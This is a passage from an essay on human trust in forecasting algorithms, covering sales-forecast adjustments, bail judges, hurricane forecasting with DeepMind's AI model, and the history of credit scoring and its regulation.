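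### Adjusted sales forecasts

Overriding a formula has its best record in sales forecasting. Manufacturers and retailers use software to forecast demand for thousands of products, and their planners adjust many of the figures by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). At three of the companies, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

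Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, which were also more likely to be in the wrong direction.

A planner usually needs a definite reason to make a large change. She might know that a supermarket is about to stop stocking a product, which the software can't infer from past sales. This is a business version of the broken-leg case. Small changes probably come more often from a feeling that the figure is a little low, or from a wish to seem useful. The failure of so many increases suggests that planners are optimistic, like the Google employees who bet that their own projects would finish on time.

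Small changes to forecasts were the least useful kind in these companies, but letting people make them was the remedy for algorithm aversion that worked best in the laboratory. A company could allow small changes if its planners would otherwise abandon the software. Otherwise, it would do better to block them and ask for a written reason for each large change.

### What the good overriders knew

The best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference in the judges' performance to how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

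When the researchers surveyed the judges about setting money bail, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk. Angelova and colleagues compare the better judges to superforecasters, who are also good at separating useful information from noise.

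By this standard, a leader has a good reason to override an AI forecast if she knows a specific fact that the system lacks and that would clearly change the answer. For example, a finance minister who has already decided to resign knows better than any AI system whether she will do so this month. A general impression of the country's mood or a recent disaster elsewhere is a much weaker reason. AI forecasters also search the news, so they already have many of the facts that a formula from 1954 would have missed. That leaves fewer facts that would justify an override, most of them secret or very recent.

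Leaders who believe they are among the best 10% will find this hard to check. The good judges were similar to the others in age and politics, and no more experienced. The only notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify them. A minister who overrides an AI forecast ten times a year would need about 60 years to build up as many cases.

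## Weather forecasting and credit scoring, where algorithms were adopted

Optimists can point to weather forecasting and American lending, where people handed much of their predicting to algorithms. Forecasters build their forecasts on computer models, and lenders routinely use credit scores to decide who gets a loan. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why they adopted these algorithms, since doctors and judges neglected many formulas that were also accurate. Forecasters and lenders learned of their mistakes more reliably than doctors and judges did, and suffered more from them.

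### Computer forecasts since 1950

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts by solving simplified equations of the atmosphere on ENIAC, an early computer. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. The US government began issuing computer forecasts routinely in 1955. Frederick Shuman, who later directed the National Meteorological Center, recalls in *History of Numerical Weather Prediction at the National Meteorological Center* (1989) that the early ones were worse than those meteorologists drew by hand. The computer forecasts took about three years to become useful.

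The models were still poor at predicting local weather. In 1972 Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry described model output statistics, a method that corrects a model's forecasts for a town by comparing its past forecasts with the weather that followed. If a valley is usually 3 degrees colder on clear nights than the model predicts, the method subtracts 3 degrees from the forecast for those nights. This was the kind of statistical prediction Meehl had urged on psychologists since 1954, and weather forecasters were using it daily within a few years.

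Weather forecasters still edited the models' output after adopting them. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (2005), Baars and Mass compared a year of human forecasts for 29 American locations with an average of several statistically corrected model forecasts. The average was at least as accurate as the human forecasts at almost every location. Human forecasters were most useful for the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

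AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving physics equations. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model has long been among the world's best, made an AI model part of its official service. The Centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. It still runs the physics-based model, and the AI model relies on that older system for its estimate of current weather.

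### Keeping score

Weather forecasters learned early that a raw success rate can mislead. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts had been correct. Critics soon pointed out that, because tornadoes are rare, always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The Brier score began as a way to check weather forecasts. US forecasts have given the public the chance of rain as a percentage since the 1960s.

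The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position (its track) and maximum wind speed (its intensity) every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, score these forecasts against a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms, but no information about the state of the atmosphere. In 2025, its two-day forecasts missed the position of Atlantic storms by an average of 190.6 nautical miles. The official forecasts missed by an average of 53.4, so their skill, the percentage reduction in error from the baseline, was 72%.

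Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps distinguish bad forecasting from a season that was hard to predict. In 2025, official three-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' wind speeds had errors 45% larger than the average for the previous five years. But several storms strengthened unusually fast, and the baseline's errors grew by 65%. Skill, the percentage by which the official errors are smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 43% to 50%. A decision-maker who saw only the raw errors might have concluded that the forecasters were getting worse.

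The National Hurricane Center also publishes a database of the errors in its individual forecasts since 1970. It has yearly targets under a federal law on government performance, and in 2025 it missed both of its Atlantic targets for forecasts two days ahead, narrowly for track and by 3.7 knots for wind speed. Hardly any ministry or intelligence agency publishes its errors in this way.

### The AI model's first hurricane season

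The forecasters had good reason to be satisfied with their own work before AI arrived. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that official Atlantic track forecasts in 2024 were the most accurate ever at every range.

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. The most successful came from Google DeepMind, which had trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It produced 50 possible outcomes for each storm, and forecasters could look at the spread or the average. According to Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, Google let forecasters test the model on past storms before the season began. The model did well enough for the Center to consider it alongside its many other models.

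These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles. They cover only occasions when all the main models were available, so the official figures differ slightly from the one above.

| Days ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
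| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The errors in maximum wind speed, in knots, were closer, and in the eastern Pacific the official forecasts were better.

| Days ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
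| 4 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead on short-range Atlantic tracks as slight, which seems an understatement given that its errors were 15–18% smaller at one to three days. But the sample is small. The Atlantic five-day figures are based on 59 forecasts from a few storms, and forecasts made six hours apart tend to have similar errors. The human forecasters could also see the AI forecast before making their own, so the two weren't independent.

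### Hurricane Melissa

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm moving slowly towards Jamaica, and the models predicted different paths for it. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster on duty explained that he gave weight to the AI models' tracks because they had been the season's best guidance so far.

He was more cautious about the storm's strength. About 40 of DeepMind's 50 scenarios showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest class of hurricane. He wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and predicted a peak of 135 knots, just below Category 5. The Center changed its forecast soon after. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Melissa came ashore on 28 October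 with winds of 160 knots.

This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. With lives at stake, an official relied on a new AI model and wrote at the time that he did so because of its record. The model influenced a major warning about five months after its first live season began.

The forecasters had also seen the AI model make mistakes. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that traditional models did better on some storms. The forecasters still gained confidence in the AI model, unlike participants in the algorithm aversion experiments, who lost confidence after watching a model err. Forecasters probably don't expect any model to be perfect, because they see every model's errors beside their own several times a day.

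Opacity hasn't stopped meteorologists from using the model either. It predicts a hurricane's strength using a much coarser grid than experts thought necessary, and Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that nobody fully understands why it succeeds. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says in an interview with Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

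### Turning a record into a weight

Hurricane forecasters already had a procedure for deciding how much to trust a new model. They combine models into a consensus forecast, and the most sophisticated version weights each model by its past performance and corrects its known biases. CIRA, a research institute that works with the Center, reported in *New Publication* (2026) that by April 2026 DeepMind's results had prompted work to add its model to these combinations.

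Suppose a forecaster has two unbiased models with typical errors of 66.5 and 128.6 nautical miles, the three-day Atlantic averages for DeepMind and the main American physics-based model. If their errors are unrelated:

- a plain average misses by about ½√(66.5² + 128.6²) ≈ 72 miles
- the best weighting gives DeepMind 128.6² / (66.5² + 128.6²) ≈ 79% and misses by about 59 miles

The plain average is less accurate than DeepMind alone, but the weighted average is more accurate than either model. In practice the models' errors are partly related, so the gain is smaller than it would be if they were independent. The weaker model is still worth including, and forecasters can rely heavily on AI without relying on it alone. Intelligence analysts have no agreed formula for combining a market price or an AI forecast with a colleague's opinion.

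### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts seems to have grown. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), reports preliminary figures to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and Pacific. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the weighted consensus was more accurate than both.

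In October, traditional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and Isaias came ashore there, at Destin. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based systems predicted landfall at least a day too late. The National Hurricane Center's forecast of the storm's strength was better than DeepMind's.

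Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so there is little evidence from that ocean. The official verification for 2025 came out in March 2026, and the one for 2026 is probably months away.

Forecasters don't extend this trust to AI in general. Track and strength are scored separately, so they can use a model for one and ignore it for the other. The European Centre's AI model was excellent on tracks in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls its wind speed forecasts a total flop. The Centre's physics-based model had the same weakness. Its two-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speeds were off by 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the simple baseline. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that, Lowry says, cut the AI model's error to a third of its previous level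 in tests on the previous year's storms.

AI also seems to perform well in the rare conditions where a track record is usually least informative. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that the two AI models in operational use outperformed the European physics-based system by a wider margin near tropical cyclones than worldwide. AI's speed also helps, because forecasters can run more scenarios and are more likely to see unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of 50 scenarios (0.99⁵⁰), but would appear in about ten of the 1,000 that Google DeepMind produced for each storm in 2026.

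### What the forecasters kept

People still write the official forecast, and one of the main things they do is keep it steady. A model's predicted track can swing every six hours, which is useless to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city, so forecasters wait to see whether a shift is real before following it. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

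Forecasters also turn the track and wind speed into warnings about floods, storm surge and damage. In *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi, one of the Center's specialists, shows DeepMind's forecast for Melissa and asks whether it gives enough information to make decisions. The Swift Centre's director complained similarly about precise forecasts that don't help ministers decide what to do.

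Some of the case for human forecasters is less convincing. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett answers "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace them, and says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, which wasn't true of storm-track forecasts in 2025. Forecasters have an interest in keeping their jobs, as did the clinicians who argued with Meehl.

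The mayor doesn't have to trust AI, because she still trusts the National Hurricane Center, whose experts decide how much weight to give each model. The hurricane case is therefore better evidence about expert advisers than about the leaders they advise.

### Weather forecasts without quick feedback

The 2025 comparison included 135 two-day forecasts for the Atlantic. A forecaster who got one such forecast a month would need more than 11 years to see that many, and Google would have replaced the model several times by then. If the Center hadn't scored every model by the same rules, it would have had to rely on Google's own tests, just as hospitals relied on Epic's when they bought its sepsis model.

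Seasonal forecasts, which predict whether the coming months will be wetter or drier than usual, come close to a natural experiment because they produce a few results a year instead of several a day. Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005), in *Weather Forecasts Are for Wimps*, studied water managers in California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC area, who had good reason to want this information but seldom used it. The managers usually blamed poor reliability, but few could say how accurate the forecasts had been or how accurate they would need to be.

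Rayner and his co-authors put more weight on cautious organisations, rules, and careers that innovation could harm but not help. Seasonal forecasts are less accurate than forecasts for tomorrow, which explains some of the difference, but not why managers didn't know the forecasts' track record.

Forecasters also behave differently when other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes. For about half a century, until 1938, the US weather service barred its forecasters from using the word "tornado", largely for fear of causing panic. A false alarm would have embarrassed the service, while the lack of a warning harmed the people in the tornado's path. The early forecasts were poor, but the ban also removed much of the incentive to improve them.

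### Credit scoring before the law required it to be sound

Most lenders started using formulas long after they had evidence that formulas worked. In *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941), the economist David Durand compared about 7,200 good and bad loans from 37 lenders and turned the differences into a points system. Applicants gained points for staying in one job or home and for having a bank account. Women got more points than men because they had repaid more reliably.

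*A survey of credit and behavioural scoring* (Thomas, 2000) recounts that during the Second World War the army was drafting experienced credit analysts, so some lenders had them write down their rules of thumb for less experienced staff to follow. In 1958 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac wrote to 50 large American lenders offering to explain credit scoring, and one replied, according to their company's history.

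Credit cards changed this in the late 1960s. Thomas says that so many people applied each day that card issuers couldn't afford to assess them all by hand. The issuers then found that scoring also predicted better than human judgment, and defaults fell by half or more. Enthusiastic early reports may have exaggerated that improvement. But if Thomas has the order right, issuers adopted scoring to handle the volume of applications and kept using it because it was accurate.

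A lender can also turn a probability into a decision without much argument. Suppose a repaid loan earns $200 and a default loses $3,000. Lending is then profitable if the risk of default is below 6.25%. If loan officers and a formula would each accept 8,000 applicants, and 6% of the officers' choices but 4% of the formula's would default, the formula prevents 160 defaults. Replacing a default with a repaid loan avoids the $3,000 loss and earns $200, so the lender gains $512,000 in total. That gain appears in the accounts of the company that chose the formula, whereas a minister who avoids a war has no comparable record of the benefit.

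*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) found that a large American car-finance company's profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan when it adopted automated scoring. About half of the increase came from screening out risky borrowers and half from lending more to safe ones.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

In 1974 Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, which outlawed Durand's extra points for women. Two years later it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. However, the rules under the law favoured formulas in one respect, because a lender could use age as a predictor only in a scoring system that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Even then, the lender could not count old age against an applicant.

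To qualify, a lender had to:

- build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period
- use it to assess creditworthiness for legitimate business purposes
- develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods
- check it again periodically and adjust it if its predictions deteriorated

Thomas thinks the Act ensured the complete acceptance of credit scoring. Under the Act, lenders risked less blame for a formula's mistakes than for a loan officer's. A bank accused of discrimination could produce a tested formula that treated every applicant alike, while a loan officer's instinct was hard to defend in court. Lenders also had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which they could do with a points system by listing where the applicant lost the most points.

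In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), the marketing scholar Noel Capon objected that lenders were using any fact that predicted default, whether or not it had a sensible connection to repaying a loan. His complaint, like those about court risk scores, was about fairness rather than accuracy.

### A shared score and two large buyers

Until 1989, a lender usually had to commission a formula based on its own customers. This was expensive, and a small bank with few past loans could not do it at all. That year Fair Isaac introduced a general score, now known as the FICO score, calculated from the files that credit bureaus already held. Any lender could buy it cheaply, and a score of 700 meant much the same to different banks and investors.

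Mortgage lenders still mostly relied on human underwriters in 1995, when Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that bought a large share of American mortgages, told them to use credit scores. Freddie Mac advised a basic review for borrowers above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. Banks that hoped to sell their mortgages had a strong reason to follow this guidance, even if their underwriters distrusted statistics.

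The agencies did have evidence that automated underwriting was accurate. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) describes a test in which human underwriters reviewed loans that Freddie Mac had already bought. The humans would have accepted about half of the loans and the automated system nearly nine in ten, yet the system predicted default more accurately. Some of the authors worked for Freddie Mac, which had built the system. But 54 years had passed since Durand's study.

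Small-business lenders were slow to adopt credit scoring because businesses vary more than households, and no single bank had enough failed loans to build a good formula. Loretta Mester explains in *What's the Point of Credit Scoring?* (1997) that Fair Isaac solved this by pooling data from 17 banks. Without pooled data, bankers could reasonably have kept objecting that nobody had shown the method worked for them. Scoring also spread because it cut the work on a loan decision from about 12½ hours to less than an hour.

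### Loan officers and the 620 line

Some loan officers worked around credit scores even after their bank had officially adopted them. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a large European bank that paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. When the bank's formula rejected an applicant, officers often re-entered the details with small changes until the score passed.

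A score can also improve people's own judgment. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial with a bank's small-business loan committees. Committees worked harder and decided more cases themselves, even when they expected to see the score only after forming their own opinion. Knowing that their opinion would soon be compared with a score seems to have improved it. An AI forecast delivered after a ministry's own discussion might have the same effect.

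The mortgage boom of the 2000s shows what can happen when the user of a credit score no longer bears the losses from its errors. Many lenders sold their loans to investors soon after making them, and investors treated a score of 620 as the line between acceptable and doubtful borrowers. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues compared borrowers just above the line with those just below it. Borrowers just above it had slightly better scores and should have defaulted slightly less, but they defaulted about 10–25% more often. Their loans were easier to sell, and lenders apparently relied on the score instead of checking them as carefully as borrowers below the line, whose loans they might have to keep.
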